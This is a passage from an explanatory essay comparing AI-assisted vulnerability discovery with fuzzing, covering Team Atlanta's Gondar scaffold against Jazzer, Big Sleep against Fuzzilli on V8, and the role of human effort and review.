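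More elaborate scaffolds don't always help. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find errors that don't cause a crash, and the simplest methods worked best. Scaffolds can be more useful for memory-safety bugs because AddressSanitizer can confirm them, as in Anthropic's scan of radare2. Even so, Anthropic's FFmpeg search used a fairly plain scaffold.

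### More processors for the fuzzer

The old fuzzing may just have needed more computing power. Team Atlanta tested this possibility in *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*. After winning DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the team assembled 54 known vulnerabilities in 22 open-source Java projects. It ran Jazzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Java, on each target for 12 hours with 3 processor cores, and then for 24 hours with 50 cores.

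Jazzer triggered 8 of the 54 in both runs. The larger run used about 33 times as many core-hours and reached the dangerous line of code in 29 cases instead of 26, but it triggered none of the extra three. Half of the targets reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes.

The fuzzer never reached 25 of the vulnerabilities and reached another 21 without triggering them. Many needed an input with a particular structure, such as a valid archive containing a file with a carefully chosen name. Random changes usually break such structures, as they do the nested boxes in MP4 files, no matter how many processors the fuzzer runs on.

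Team Atlanta then added Gondar, a scaffold in which language models work alongside the fuzzer Jazzer. One agent reads the code and writes inputs that should reach a dangerous line. Another tries to modify the inputs that reach it so that they trigger the bug. The agents and the fuzzer continually exchange inputs, including failed attempts that the fuzzer might correct.

Gondar triggered 41 of the 54 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It triggered 35 with GLM-5, an open-weight model, for $392, and 37 or more with the other leading models for roughly $2,400 to $3,100. With GPT-5 nano, the cheapest model, it triggered 27 for $182. The large Jazzer run cost $3,264.

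A scaffold with a cheap model added 19 vulnerabilities to the fuzzer's 8, and a much better model added another 14. Not all 19 can be credited to the scaffold, because it can't do anything without a model. Still, the cheap model in this scaffold did far better than a fuzzer with many times its budget.

Removing either agent made the system less effective. Without the agent that writes inputs to reach dangerous code, the number of vulnerabilities reached fell from 42 to 29. Without the agent that tries to trigger them, the number triggered fell from 37 to 18. That was still more than twice as many as Jazzer triggered by itself, apparently because the remaining agent gave it much better starting inputs. Seven vulnerabilities appeared only when the agents and fuzzer worked together.

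Only 19 of the 54 vulnerabilities came from real public records. Twenty came from the contest the team designed its system for, and the team planted the other 15 itself. Java also checks array bounds, so the bugs mostly involve misuse of files, commands and data formats rather than buffer overflows. I expect the plateau to carry over to media libraries better than the exact numbers will.

 

Extra processors help when a harness is new and coverage is still growing, as in ImageMagick's first months on OSS-Fuzz. Once coverage levels off, most of the fuzzer's work repeats what it has already done. A model's runs vary more, so another run over the same file can find something the last one missed. That is presumably why Anthropic did a thousand runs over OpenBSD.

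### A fuzzer and a model on the same engine

Most comparisons set a new model against whatever fuzzing already existed. When Google's Big Sleep found a memory-safety bug in the database SQLite in 2024, its developers could not find the bug again by fuzzing. According to ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*, they still thought a fuzzer made for the target would be at least as effective.

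*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares Big Sleep with that kind of fuzzer, Google's Fuzzilli, which generates JavaScript programs to test JavaScript engines. The target was V8, the engine in Chrome. Both systems search newly added code automatically. Fuzzilli usually picks up a change within hours, while Big Sleep reviews changes once a day and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Groß counted their reports from April to September 2026.

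| What counts | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 45 | 37 |

The lead changes twice between Big Sleep and Fuzzilli as the counting rule gets stricter. Big Sleep's early reports included many genuine faults in V8's configuration that had little effect on security. Fuzzilli's reports included many duplicates that ClusterFuzz hadn't recognized. In one case, ClusterFuzz filed a Fuzzilli report and closed it the same day, probably because developers had just fixed the bug under another report.

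The strictest of the three rules is the most sensible, though it can drop a real discovery because another report of the same bug arrived first. The difference between 45 and 37 is small enough to be chance, and Groß calls it roughly a tie.

Groß also used the bug tracker to measure the overlap between the vulnerabilities Big Sleep and Fuzzilli found, and got 25%. This method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that Big Sleep cannot report a bug that developers have already fixed because Fuzzilli found it. Groß therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated that both systems could have found about 60% of them, which leaves about 40% that only one could have found.

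The 25% figure describes how often the two systems duplicated each other's work during those six months. The 60% figure is more useful for deciding whether one could replace the other, and it suggests that dropping either would leave a substantial number of bugs unfound. Groß recommends using both. The comparison doesn't include cost, since Google hasn't tuned either system to find bugs as cheaply as possible.

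The numbers don't apply directly to media libraries. Few of those have a fuzzer as good as Fuzzilli, which produces valid programs much as Morales's generator produced valid MP4 files. A model would probably beat ordinary harnesses by a wider margin than it did on V8, though good generators for the main formats would remove some of that lead. Groß's systems also looked at recent changes, while finding a bug from 2003 means searching a whole library without a recent change to start from.

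The partial overlap between the bugs that fuzzing finds and those that reading the code finds is more likely to carry over, because the causes of the FFmpeg and libwebp bugs both support it. Fuzzing had almost no chance of finding the libwebp bug, but a fuzzer can try millions of odd combinations of lengths that someone reading the code might never think to check.

### The people around the tools

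Human effort is the hardest factor to hold constant. CERT Polska notes that each fuzzing run takes many hours of preparation, work that its own system is meant to take over. Much of the gain from AI-written harnesses may come from saving this time. A person could have written the missing harnesses for GStreamer, and Morales eventually did. But a model that can write one in minutes makes it worthwhile to test formats that nobody would have spent a week on.

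This kind of gain doesn't require the model to find anything that people can't. Comparing harnesses that a person and a model wrote for the same function won't reveal it. To measure it, researchers would have to give two similar teams the same library and the same number of hours, and give only one team a model.

The people who use a model also affect what it finds. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that results may depend less on full autonomy than on how well people direct the models and check their work. Anthropic, for example, hired security professionals to check reports before sending them to maintainers. The professionals agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. That is good evidence that the model can sort its own findings by severity, although the professionals could see its rating and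 may have leaned towards it.

Expertise may matter less as models improve. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete result the next morning. The computer scientist who spent a weekend with Claude earlier in 2026 was also new to this work but found nothing meaningful in the image parsers. The engineers had a stronger model, but they probably also had colleagues who had already built the scaffold, so the difference can't be attributed to the model alone.
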